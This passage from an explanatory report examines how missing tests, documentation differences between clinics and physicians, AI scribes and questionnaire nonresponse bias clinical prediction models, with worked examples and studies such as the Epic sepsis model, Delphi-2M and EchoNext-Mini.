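The model is perfectly calibrated and ranks patients fairly well at hospital A, but at hospital B it predicts an average risk more than twice the actual one and cannot rank patients at all.

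Giving the model the lactate result as well would solve only part of the problem. A normal result at hospital A comes from a patient whose condition worried a clinician enough to order the test, whereas most normal results at hospital B come from patients no clinician was worried about. The model would therefore still tend to overestimate the risk of these hospital B patients.

The same model can also underestimate risk for a group of patients within hospital A. If clinicians tested only 15% of a group that was just as ill as the others, the model would predict an average risk of 6.4% for that group instead of 8.8%.

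### Why the data cannot reveal the missing values

A developer would like to know whether untested patients have the same lactate levels as tested ones. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records apart from lactate. Clinicians test 300 of them and find high lactate in 120. Here is one way the full data could look:

| | High lactate | Normal lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 120 | 180 | 300 |
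| Not tested | 280 | 420 | 700 |
| Share tested | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Here is another:

| | High lactate | Normal lactate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not tested | 30 | 670 | 700 |
| Share tested | 80% | 21% | 30% |

In the first table, clinicians test patients regardless of their lactate, so the values are missing at random. In the second, they test most patients with high lactate and few of the others, so the values are missing not at random. The developer sees only the top row and the number of untested patients, which are the same in both tables, and so could not tell the two cases apart even with data from a million such patients.

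A developer who assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones would estimate 280 high values among the untested. That estimate is correct in the first case but more than nine times the true number in the second.

Patients' later outcomes can provide a clue. If untested patients die much less often than tested ones, the first table is less plausible but still possible, because the untested patients could be healthier in ways other than lactate.

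### Four ways to handle missing inputs

Developers have four main options, and each relies on an assumption about why values are missing.

| Method | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete-case analysis | Drop every patient who lacks any input | Among patients with the same inputs, those with complete records have the same risk as the rest |
| Imputation | Fill each blank with an estimate | For most versions, values are missing at random |
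| Missingness indicators | Fill each blank with a fixed value and add an input that marks it as missing | Clinicians will keep choosing what to measure in the same way |
| Pattern submodels | Train a separate model for each combination of available inputs | Clinicians' choices stay the same, and each combination has enough patients |

Complete-case analysis is often impractical with health records. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) studied an index that counts how many of ten measurements, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, are at unhealthy levels. Of the 707 patients, 706 had no result for creatinine clearance, one of the ten measurements, so a complete-case analysis would have kept at most one patient. The resulting model also could not make a prediction for anyone with a missing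 value.

Imputation methods range from inserting the median to predicting each missing value from the patient's other values. Multiple imputation fills in each missing value several times with some random variation, makes a prediction from each completed dataset and combines the predictions. Any imputation method has to work for a new patient whose outcome is still unknown.

A missingness indicator lets the model estimate the risk of untested patients directly. With one input x, and r equal to 1 if a clinician measured it and 0 otherwise, a logistic regression has the form

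$$\text{log-odds} = \alpha + \beta\, r\, x + \gamma\,(1 - r).$$

For an untested patient, the log-odds are α + γ, which the model fits to the outcomes of untested patients in training. The fixed value that replaces the missing test result makes no difference here, because γ adjusts to it.

#### The bloodstream-infection study

Gao and colleagues compared all of these approaches except complete-case analysis and pattern submodels at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. Each day, they predicted the risk that a patient with a catheter in a large vein would develop a bloodstream infection from it within seven days. The data covered 30,862 periods of catheter use in 2012 and 2013, of which 970 led to an infection. They split the data at random into training and validation sets 100 times.

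Missingness indicators performed best, with an average AUC of up to 0.782, depending on the day, compared with 0.776 for filling blanks with the median or most common value and 0.768 for a single regression-based imputation. More elaborate imputation methods were no better than indicators alone, and combining the two raised the highest AUC only to 0.783. Gao and colleagues concluded that a missing measurement was itself informative, since in many cases a clinician had seen no need for it.

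The differences are small, and the design favored the indicators because the training and validation patients came from the same hospital in the same two years, so the reasons for missing values could not change between the two groups. These reasons do change over time. For example, Gao and colleagues report that doctors at the hospital rarely ordered ciclosporin, one of the model's inputs, after 2017.

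#### The allostatic-load study

Weavil and colleagues studied far fewer patients and got a different result. They used the ten-measurement index of allostatic load (the physical strain of long-term stress) to predict hospital admission among 707 patients at a North Carolina health system. Only 117 were admitted.

The simplest versions summarized the index in one or two numbers. One used the share of a patient's available measurements that were unhealthy. Others counted all missing measurements as healthy, counted them all as unhealthy, or added the number missing as a second input. These choices made little difference with logistic regression, where the AUCs were 0.62 to 0.63 on the training data and 0.60 to 0.61 in cross-validation, which tests a model on patients left out of its training.

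Pattern submodels did much better on the training data, with an AUC of 0.72, but in cross-validation their predictions had almost no relationship to who was admitted. The calibration slope was about 0, where 1 is ideal. The patients had 16 combinations of available measurements, so there were only about seven admissions per combination on average, and some combinations had a single patient.

The study provides less evidence about separate indicators for each measurement. The researchers could not cross-validate the model that used them, partly because only two patients had no recorded body mass index. The results therefore do not contradict those from Leuven, but they show that methods that look best on the training data can fail when there are few patients.

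#### What imputation cannot correct

Imputation can carry an error from tested patients to untested ones. Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, examined 11,362 intensive care stays. Clinicians measured lactate on the first day in 50.6% of them. Mortality was 18.4% among tested patients and 10.3% among the others.

Delord trained a model on the tested patients, using inputs that nearly everyone had, such as age, heart rate and level of consciousness. For the untested patients, it predicted an average risk of 12.3%, about 2 percentage points too high. Delord then added lactate to the model and imputed it for the untested patients, but the predictions were still 2 points too high.

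The reason is mathematical. Let z stand for lactate, x for the other inputs and y for death. Imputation draws z from the values of tested patients with the same x, so the average prediction for an untested patient is

$$\int P(y=1 \mid x, z, \text{tested})\; p(z \mid x, \text{tested})\, dz = P(y=1 \mid x, \text{tested}).$$

The right-hand side is the risk of a tested patient with the same x, which is what the model without lactate predicted.

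As in the study of ECG models, the error arises because clinicians chose whom to test partly based on signs that the model did not include. For example, 78.1% of tested patients were on a ventilator on the first day, compared with 44.1% of untested patients, but ventilation was not an input. Delord recommends recalibrating the predictions separately for tested and untested patients. A missingness indicator does something similar by giving untested patients their own baseline risk.

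### Filters for complete records

Many researchers avoid blanks by keeping only patients whose records look complete. In 2025, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 such filters, one at a time, to nearly 12 million records. The records came from two American medical centers, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia University in New York, and from All of Us and UK Biobank, a British research study of about 500,000 volunteers. Some filters removed most of the patients:

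| Share of patients who remain | Cedars-Sinai | Columbia | All of Us | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41.3% | 72.4% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Records spanning at least one year | 43.0% | 57.3% | 0.9% | 44.1% |
| Records spanning at least six years | 18.2% | 44.3% | 0.7% | 43.2% |

(The low figures for All of Us probably reflect how that dataset stores dates, since 99.7% of its participants had an outpatient visit.)

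At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, 18 of the 19 filters removed American Indian and Alaska Native patients at the highest rate, usually followed by Black patients. In UK Biobank, the filters removed Black participants at the highest rate. In All of Us, which deliberately recruits underrepresented groups, the filters removed similar shares of most groups, though those based on record length removed a larger share of Asian participants.

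With millions of patients, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the number of affected filters does not show how large the gaps were. The comparison also leaves out patients whose race was unknown, who made up 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia, and the filters removed these patients most of all. People who have little contact with a hospital probably have fewer chances to state their race, so the true differences between groups could be larger or smaller.

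Like a rule that requires several visits, these filters leave a dataset of people who are sicker or have better access to care. Acitores Cortina and colleagues did not train models on the filtered data, so the effect on predictions is unknown. They recommend using only the filters a study needs and reporting each group's size before and after filtering.

### Delphi-2M and models of whole health histories

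Larger models can learn patterns of missing data without anyone adding an indicator. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured this in Delphi-2M, the model it introduced. Delphi-2M adapts GPT-2, an early language model, to health histories. Instead of words, it receives a patient's sequence of diagnoses, with the age at which each first appeared, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It predicts the rates of 1,256 diagnoses and death, and the time until the next one.

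Delphi-2M was trained on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants. Its AUC averaged about 0.76 across diseases for the next diagnosis, and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

UK Biobank combines diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practices, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source is available for every participant and period. A participant whose hospital records are missing therefore lacks a whole set of diagnoses, and Delphi-2M learned which diagnoses tend to come from the same source. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average in people whose history included other hospital records than in people whose history did not. For septicemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, the predicted rate was eight times higher; 93% of septicemia cases in UK Biobank came from hospital records.

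Some of this difference may be real. People who have been in hospital are often sicker than those who haven't, and one serious illness can lead to another. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that some associations may reflect true paths to diagnosis or groups of diseases that doctors diagnose in the same setting, but they judged that others arose because UK Biobank combined its sources incompletely. They did not estimate how much of the tenfold difference is an artifact. To the extent that it is, two people with the same illnesses would get very different predictions because UK Biobank had hospital records for only one of them.

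The researchers also tested Delphi-2M, without retraining it, on 1.93 million people in Danish registries. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later UK Biobank data. The Danish diagnoses came from a national hospital register, so differences between sources could not have helped the model much. The small drop suggests that most of the model's ability to rank patients does not depend on UK Biobank's gaps. However, an AUC cannot show whether the predicted rates were right.

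Delphi-2M resembles a foundation model, a large model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. In *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, Zheng (2026) warns that training such models on raw health records can build clinicians' and billing departments' habits into them. A test may be absent because a clinician considered it unnecessary, and a diagnosis may be present only because an insurer required it. Every tool later built on the model could inherit these patterns. Zheng proposes finding low-quality and biased records before training but does not measure the size of the problem, so Delphi-2M provides the more direct evidence.

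### A sepsis model that followed clinicians' actions

The Epic sepsis model is an example of a warning system whose inputs include signs that clinicians are already worried. Epic Systems, a large American vendor of EHR software, built it to warn hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis. The model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the Epic Sepsis Model's scores in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers treated the first such order as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. For each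 of three points in the stay, they took the patient's highest score up to that point and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, as the hospital did.

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases with an alert | Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

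Before clinicians acted, the sepsis model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of patients picked at random would also have had sepsis. Excluding scores after a blood culture order lowered the AUC to 0.53, while excluding scores after a fluid order lowered it only to 0.61.

Researcher Jenna Wiens suspected that some of a sepsis detection model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'*, 2024). For example, clinicians usually order a blood culture after they notice symptoms.

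Part of the drop may have other causes. Earlier scores use less information about the patient. Patients who developed sepsis also met the criteria for it after a median of 5 hours, while the other patients stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. Many patients without sepsis therefore had more time to reach a high score by chance, which would lower the AUC.

Epic replied that other organizations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Both findings could be true, because an alert that arrives after a blood culture order could still speed up antibiotics even if it gives the clinician no new information about who is at risk.

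### When to use missingness as a signal

The main argument for using missingness as a predictor is that it improves predictions while clinical practice is stable. In Leuven, missingness indicators did at least as well as elaborate imputation and took less computing time. Leaving them out can also bias predictions. In Delord's data, the model without an indicator overestimated the risk of patients who had no lactate test, and imputing the missing values did not help.

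The main argument against using missingness as a predictor is that clinical practice changes, sometimes for reasons unrelated to patients' health. Gao and colleagues imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check. Entries that had been a sign of trouble would then appear for every patient. A model's recommendations could have a similar effect if they led clinicians to order more tests.

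Whether clinicians' orders are suitable inputs also depends on the model's purpose. A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need can reasonably use them, because it does not matter who first noticed that a patient was ill. An early warning system has to identify patients whose illness clinicians have not yet recognized, so a model that reproduces clinicians' suspicions can have a high AUC and still be of little use.

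Retraining after a change in practice can correct the average risk, but it cannot restore lost information. If hospital B retrained the lactate model on its own patients, the model would predict a risk of 8.8% for all of them.

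## Differences in practice between clinics

If social groups attend different clinics, differences in the clinics' recording errors can contribute to a gap between the groups in the training data, even when each clinic makes the same errors for all of its patients.

### Equal error within clinics, unequal error between groups

Suppose two clinics have 1,000 patients each. At both, 15% of patients at every income level have a certain disease, and neither clinic records the disease in someone who doesn't have it. The first clinic records 90% of its cases and the second 60%. Low-income patients make up 20% of the first clinic's patients and 80% of the second's.

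| | Patients | True cases | Recorded cases | Recorded prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income, first clinic | 200 | 30 | 27 | 13.5% |
| Low-income, second clinic | 800 | 120 | 72 | 9.0% |
| **All low-income patients** | 1,000 | 150 | 99 | 9.9% |
| Others, first clinic | 800 | 120 | 108 | 13.5% |
| Others, second clinic | 200 | 30 | 18 | 9.0% |
| **All other patients** | 1,000 | 150 | 126 | 12.6% |

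A group's recording sensitivity is the average of the clinics' sensitivities, weighted by where the group's cases receive care:

$$Se_{\text{group}} = \sum_{c} P(\text{clinic } c \mid \text{case, group}) \times Se_c.$$

This gives a sensitivity of 0.66 for low-income patients and 0.84 for the others. With two clinics, the gap is the difference in attendance between the groups multiplied by the difference in sensitivity between the clinics, which here is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The gap disappears if both groups attend the clinics in the same proportions or if the clinics record equally well.

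An audit of either clinic alone would find no difference between income groups. Someone who saw only the pooled data might wrongly conclude that low-income patients are healthier, or that clinicians overlook disease in them.

A model given patients' income, or addresses that reveal it, but no information about their clinics would predict an average risk of 9.9% for low-income patients and 12.6% for the others. It would predict 9.9% even for a low-income patient at the first clinic, which records disease well.

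### What varies between clinics

Clinics differ in how readily they order tests, which devices and laboratories they use, how they code, what templates their software provides and how long each visit lasts. Hospitals also differ in which patient portal functions they offer.

Song, Skinner and colleagues followed 51,914 Medicare patients who changed region once between 2001 and 2003, to separate the effect of local practice from that of patients' health (*Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, 2010). They sorted regions into five groups by intensity of care. Before moving, people from the same group of regions mostly had similar numbers of diagnoses, wherever they later went. Among people from the least intensive regions, the average number of serious chronic conditions on record rose by 62% for those who moved to a similar region and by 101% for those who moved to a more intensive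 one. Each step up in intensity group added 5.9% to the risk score Medicare uses to set payments.

Moving is unlikely to cause that much illness. However, the study cannot show which regions diagnosed patients more accurately, because the added diagnoses could be real disease that doctors elsewhere missed or mild findings of little importance. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes researchers who suggest that where doctors test more, the typical patient with a diagnosis is less sick. If so, the same diagnosis code would carry a lower risk of death in regions that test more, and a model trained there would underestimate the risk in regions that test less.

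*Regional variation in diagnostic intensity of dementia among older U.S. adults* (2024) compared the number of new dementia diagnoses in each region with the number expected from its population, risk factors and intensity of care. The ratio of actual to expected diagnoses ranged from 0.69 to 1.47, so similar people were about twice as likely to be diagnosed in some regions as in others. The data covered 306 regions and 143,029 people newly diagnosed in 2019, according to Michigan Medicine's *Same person. Different place. Twice the odds of a dementia diagnosis*. The ratio varied most for Black patients, Hispanic patients and people aged 66 to 74, so local practice seems to matter more for some groups than for others. Some of the variation could also reflect real differences in risk that the expected numbers missed.

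Devices and testing methods can vary even within one organization. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* (Ong, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 85,444 patients from Moorfields Eye Hospital, which runs 27 centers in and around London. The retinal scans came from five scanner models, and the clinical data from two EHR systems. Staff tested vision with several kinds of chart, with patients wearing their glasses, looking through a pinhole or using no correction. The results were converted to one scale, but those measured with and without glasses are still not equivalent. If clinics in poorer areas keep old devices for longer, a device's error will appear in the data as a difference between social groups.

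Financial incentives affect how facilities code diagnoses. *Too Sick to be True?* found that after Medicare announced a new payment system for nursing facilities, they recorded 0.83 more diagnoses per claim than hospital trends predicted, an increase of 7.1%. Coding can also change quickly within one region. *Discrepancies in the register of primary health care visits* found that the recorded rate of circulatory disease in North Ostrobothnia, Finland, grew by 28.5% a year from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, the rate more than quadruples in six years, far faster than circulatory disease itself could plausibly increase.

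### Documentation by individual physicians

Much of the variation lies between colleagues. Cohen, Friedman and colleagues, in *Variation in Physicians’ Electronic Health Record Documentation and Potential Patient Harm*, used click logs from one EHR vendor covering 170,332 visits to 809 primary care physicians in June 2012. For each physician, they calculated the share of visits at which anyone in the practice completed each of 15 parts of the record. Ten parts varied little, but five varied enormously, including these four:

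| Part of the record | Median physician | Middle half of physicians | Share of variation between physicians in the same practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem list (current and long-term conditions) | 33.7% | 3.5% to 76.6% | 70.1% |
| Assessment and diagnosis | 13.4% | 2.6% to 62.9% | 76.0% |
| Review of systems (questions about symptoms) | 73.5% | 32.9% to 95.2% | 67.7% |
| Social history | 76.1% | 39.5% to 92.8% | 62.2% |

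Staff interviewed at ten Michigan practices attributed the differences mainly to personal preference, made possible by software that offers several places to record the same fact. Some physicians tick boxes and others type, so a developer who extracts only the boxes will miss diagnoses that were correctly recorded in typed text. The click logs therefore measure where and how often physicians document, not how accurately.

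The last column of the table matters for the two-clinic example. If chance determines which physician in a practice each patient sees, differences between colleagues roughly cancel out across social groups. A gap between those groups can then come only from the remaining 30% or so of the variation in problem lists, which lies between practices, organizations and states. But if one physician sees most of a practice's uninsured patients, that physician's habits create a gap within the practice.

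Templates can improve records, but staff need time to fill them in. *The Impact of Structured and Standardized Documentation on Documentation Quality* found that quality scores for outpatient notes were 20% higher after several centers introduced structured recording. *Wound care practices across two acute care settings* compared two hospitals and found that the one with a fully integrated EHR often had sparse structured sections, because each section took nurses so long to complete. A model trained on those sections could wrongly treat patients as healthy when nurses were too busy to record their problems.

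Free-text notes also differ between clinics. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* cites an earlier study of two Mayo Clinic sites, which found that notes varied enough in structure and meaning to affect how well language software from one site worked at the other.

### The conjecture about teaching clinics

Gianfrancesco and colleagues conjectured that poorer patients tend to attend teaching clinics whose records are less accurate or simply different. They cited only *Potentially missed detection with screening mammography* (Rauscher, Khan and colleagues, 2013) in support.

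That study covered 149 Chicago patients with breast cancer who had had a mammogram within the two years before the one that found the cancer. Radiologists had read the earlier mammogram as showing no cancer. A specialist who didn't know the original reading then checked it for a suspicious lesion in the part of the breast where the cancer later appeared, and found one in 46% of cases. The figure was 65% for patients with incomes below $30,000 and 36% for those with higher incomes. It was also higher for patients with less education (58% versus 39%) and for those without private insurance (63% versus 40%).

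These results support the idea that clinicians miss more disease in poorer patients, although the sample is small. They provide little evidence about teaching clinics, because the main comparisons were between types of patients, and none about how well anyone documents care.

Other mammography research tends to favor academic hospitals. In a companion study, *Mammogram image quality as a potential contributor to disparities in breast cancer*, Rauscher, Conant and colleagues (2013) found that images from academic institutions tended to be of better quality. A researcher interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reported that academic radiologists detect more cancers than non-academic radiologists, though both groups were highly accurate. But academic radiologists are experienced specialists, so this result may not extend to teaching clinics, where trainees see many of the patients.

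There is little evidence on trainees' own notes. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* checked emergency physicians' notes against what observers saw and heard, but it included only nine physicians, all from one residency program, and no comparison group of physicians who were not in training. Primary care notes can also be inaccurate. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared notes with video recordings of 49 visits to 11 primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system. The notes omitted most of the issues that patients raised, and nearly half of the notes contained information that reviewers could not verify.

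Cohen and colleagues cite a study of 112 physicians at federally funded health centers, which are safety-net clinics that serve many poor and uninsured patients. Individual physicians updated the problem list at anywhere from 5% to 60% of visits. This range is no wider than the one in Cohen and colleagues' own national sample, although the two studies measured updates over different periods.

No published study appears to have tested whether teaching clinics keep less accurate records than other clinics by comparing records with the actual health of similar patients at both. The claim that they do is therefore unproven. It is plausible that teaching clinics document differently, given how much all practices differ, and that would be enough to bias a model. In the two-clinic example, low-income patients look healthier because the other clinic records more of its cases. The same gap could arise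 if the low-income patients' clinic kept ordinary records and the other kept unusually thorough ones.

### EchoNext-Mini and the empty field

A rule for interpreting records that is sound at one hospital can be unsafe at another. EchoNext-Mini is a public AI model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve or a weak heart muscle. Its developers trained it on data from a medical center in New York, with labels from echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart). The model predicts 11 separate conditions and the chance that a patient has at least one of them.

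If a scan report had no entry for a condition, the developers labeled the patient as not having it. This was reasonable in New York, where staff almost always filled in the fields. When physicians there checked 50 cases for each label, they found at most one error per label.

In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 45,878 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset. Using the same rule, they first found an AUC of 0.790 for structural heart disease of any kind, compared with 0.820 in New York. But staff in Boston had graded aortic regurgitation (a leaking aortic valve) and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart) in only a minority of scans, so the researchers recalculated the AUCs using only scans with an entry.

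| Condition | AUC in New York | AUC in Boston, empty field counted as no disease | AUC in Boston, only scans with an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic regurgitation | 0.740 | 0.730 | 0.634 |
| Pericardial effusion | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.680 |
| Mitral regurgitation | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Aortic stenosis | 0.859 | 0.783 | 0.782 |

When empty fields were counted as no disease, the model seemed to work almost as well in Boston as in New York for the first two conditions. Its performance was much worse when empty fields were excluded. Counting empty fields as no disease made no difference for mitral regurgitation, which staff graded in most scans.

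Otabor and colleagues expect the two estimates for each of the first two conditions to err in opposite directions, so they treat them as bounds. The higher estimate counts every ungraded patient as healthy. The model gives many of these patients low scores, and each low score counts as a success even if the patient has the disease. The lower estimate includes only patients whom staff had a clinical reason to grade. Those without the condition are likely to have other heart trouble, so they are harder to tell apart from true cases than ordinary patients are.

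This reasoning is sensible, but it does not guarantee that the true AUC lies between the estimates. If many ungraded patients had the disease and the model gave most of them low scores, the true AUC could be below both.

Cases of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, can be missed when staff leave the field for its grade empty. Staff had entered a grade in only 11.5% of scans, so Otabor and colleagues used measurements of blood flow and valve size to fill most of the gaps. Of 40,606 patients whom the original rule would have labeled healthy, 278 had the disease. These patients made up 0.7% of the supposed non-cases but about 12% of all the cases the study identified. A check of 50 supposed non-cases would probably have found no errors.

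The model's predicted risks for the individual conditions were also far too high. For pericardial effusion, the average predicted risk was 39%, while the recorded prevalence was 0.6%. The same overestimation occurred in New York, so differences in documentation did not cause it. But if a hospital corrected it by matching predictions to its own recorded prevalence, any cases missed because fields were left empty would make the corrected predictions too low.

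### Notes drafted by AI

Documentation is now also changing within clinics as clinicians adopt ambient AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note. At one large health system, more than 7,000 physicians used them in 2.5 million visits over 14 months, according to *Beyond human ears*.

Early reports suggest that AI scribes increase the number of diagnoses on record. At Texas Oncology, the average rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit, according to a study cited in *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025). At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that count toward Medicare risk scores rose by 14% per visit, according to the company that makes the scribe. A study at the University of California, San Francisco found that physicians with scribes billed for 5.8% more work but also had 2.8% more visits, so billed work rose by about 3% per visit.

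Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers privately agree that "scribes are increasing coding intensity". The cause is hard to establish from trends alone. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift toward codes for more complex visits at six health systems between 2018 and 2024, but describes the shift as likely to reflect better rules-based documentation.

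Higher diagnosis counts can mean more complete records. Dai and colleagues point out that busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions, which a scribe may capture. But higher counts can also mean that clinicians are adding diagnoses to raise payments, and a dataset of codes looks the same in both cases.

AI scribes introduce their own errors. HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026), an article for medical coders, describes a pilot in which reviewers examined 356 AI-drafted notes. They found accidental omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, although 94.7% had no significant errors. Drafts may also sound too certain. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026) reports that across 62,811 pairs of draft and edited note sections, clinicians added hedging more often than they removed it. If a clinician misses an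 overly certain sentence, the record can list a suspected disease as confirmed.

The change affects a model's inputs much as a new measuring device would. Suppose a model trained on older records multiplies the odds of a hospital admission by 1.2 for each diagnosis recorded at the latest visit. If a scribe adds 1.1 diagnoses, as happened at Texas Oncology, the predicted odds rise by about 22%. Without being any sicker, a patient with a 10% risk then gets a prediction of 12%.

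Scribes can also change labels. If a scribe records diabetes that a patient has had for ten years but no one had coded, a developer looking for new cases will count it as new. A model trained on data from the adoption period could then learn that risk jumped in the month the scribes arrived.

Comparing records from before and after the launch of an AI scribe will not cleanly separate the notes it drafted from those clinicians wrote themselves. Mass General Brigham reported that, in a study of five health systems, only 32% of clinicians with a scribe used it for more than half of their visits. Developers would need to know which notes a scribe drafted. Dai and colleagues suggest that policymakers and large health systems require transparency about AI-drafted content.

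In October 2025, the insurer Cigna began paying many claims for complex visits one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. A model that uses the paid level as a sign of severity could wrongly indicate that patients' health had improved.

Dai and colleagues also expect safety-net clinics and small practices to adopt scribes later than large health systems. In the two-clinic example, suppose a scribe raises the first clinic's sensitivity from 90% to 96% while the second clinic stays at 60%. Recorded prevalence becomes 10.1% for low-income patients and 13.3% for the others. The gap grows from 2.7 to 3.2 percentage points, even though no patient's record has become less accurate. If both clinics reached 96%, the gap would close.

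### Whether a model should know the clinic

One response to all this variation is to give the model the clinic's identity as an input. In the two-clinic example, where every patient's true risk is 15%, the inputs change the predictions as follows:

| Inputs | Low-income patients, first clinic | Others, first clinic | Low-income patients, second clinic | Others, second clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
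| Neither income nor clinic | 11.25% | 11.25% | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Income only | 9.9% | 12.6% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Clinic, with or without income | 13.5% | 13.5% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

When the clinic is included as an input, the model correctly learns that income has no effect on the disease. The clinic input accounts for the difference in recording, and patients at the same clinic get the same prediction. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know which patient characteristics predict disease.

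A gap between the groups remains because most low-income patients attend the second clinic. Their average predicted risk is still 9.9%, compared with 12.6% for the other patients. A program that admitted everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would take every patient at the first clinic and none at the second.

A developer could instead include the clinic as a predictor when training the model, then calculate every patient's risk as if they attended the first clinic. Everyone's estimated risk would be 13.5%, close to the truth. But this works only if the whole difference between the clinics comes from recording. If the second clinic had a true prevalence of 10% and recorded 90% of its cases, its recorded prevalence would also be 9%, and the adjustment would overestimate its patients' risk. Developers cannot distinguish these situations from the records alone, but they could do so by reviewing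 charts at both clinics. Data on patients who switch clinics can also help, as they did for Song and colleagues.

Including the clinic in the model can also perpetuate that clinic's recording errors. If the second clinic improved its recording sensitivity to 90%, the model would keep predicting 9% for its patients until someone retrained it. If the clinic used those predictions to decide whom to test, its sensitivity might never improve.

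A model that uses clinic identity has no training data from a new clinic, so the developer has to treat it as an average clinic or as a copy of an existing one, and either choice can be wrong. Even for clinics in the training data, clinic identity captures only part of the variation, since most of the differences that Cohen and colleagues measured were between physicians in the same practice. Gianfrancesco and colleagues noted that decision-support tools do not normally use the identity of a note's writer, and many physicians have too few patients for a model to learn their habits reliably.

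Descriptions of a clinic's practices may carry over to new clinics better than the clinic's name does. A developer could record the share of echocardiograms in which a valve was graded, the scanner model, or whether a scribe drafted the note. A new clinic could supply the same facts on its first day and update them when its practices changed. These descriptions would still miss habits that nobody had thought to measure.

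## Patient-reported outcomes and who reports them

Clinicians' habits shape most of a health record, but patients contribute directly by answering patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs), which cover things that codes leave out. After a knee replacement, a billing code shows that the operation took place, but not whether the patient can now climb stairs without pain. The KOOS-12, a common questionnaire for knee patients, covers pain, function and quality of life, with higher scores indicating better outcomes. The HOOS-12 is the equivalent for hip patients.

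Developers can use patients' questionnaire answers as labels or inputs. A model that predicts who will benefit from surgery needs a label for improvement, which usually comes from comparing a questionnaire completed before the operation with one completed a year later. A model that predicts something else, such as hospital admission, can use answers about pain, mood or symptoms as inputs.

A label for improvement requires questionnaires from both before and after surgery, and most patients lack at least one. In *Sociodemographic and Clinical Factors Associated With Response to 1-Year Postarthroplasty Patient-Reported Outcome*, Sylla, Stern and colleagues (2026) cite a national joint replacement registry in which 24% to 30% of cases had both. Medicare now penalizes hospitals that report both for fewer than half of their planned inpatient hip and knee replacements.

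### When answering depends on the outcome

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients improve after an operation. If 60% of those who improve return the questionnaire (420 people) and 40% of the other 300 do (120 people), the response rate is 54%, which would meet Medicare's requirement. Among the 540 respondents, 78% report an improvement, although the true figure for all patients is 70%.

The size of the error depends on how much more often improved patients answer:

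$$\frac{P(\text{improved} \mid \text{answered})}{P(\text{not improved} \mid \text{answered})} = \frac{P(\text{improved})}{P(\text{not improved})} \times \frac{P(\text{answered} \mid \text{improved})}{P(\text{answered} \mid \text{not improved})}.$$

Here the true odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, grow by a factor of 60/40, or 1.5, to 3.5. If that factor is the same for everyone, a model trained on the answers ranks patients correctly but overestimates every patient's chance of improvement. It predicts 60% for a patient whose true chance is 50%, and 27% for one whose true chance is 20%.

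If the link between improving and answering differs between groups, comparisons between them are also biased. Suppose 70% of patients truly improve in each of two groups. If improved patients in the first group are twice as likely to answer as the others, its improvement rate appears as 82%. If answering is unrelated to the result in the second group, its rate appears as 70%, and the operation seems to work better in the first group.

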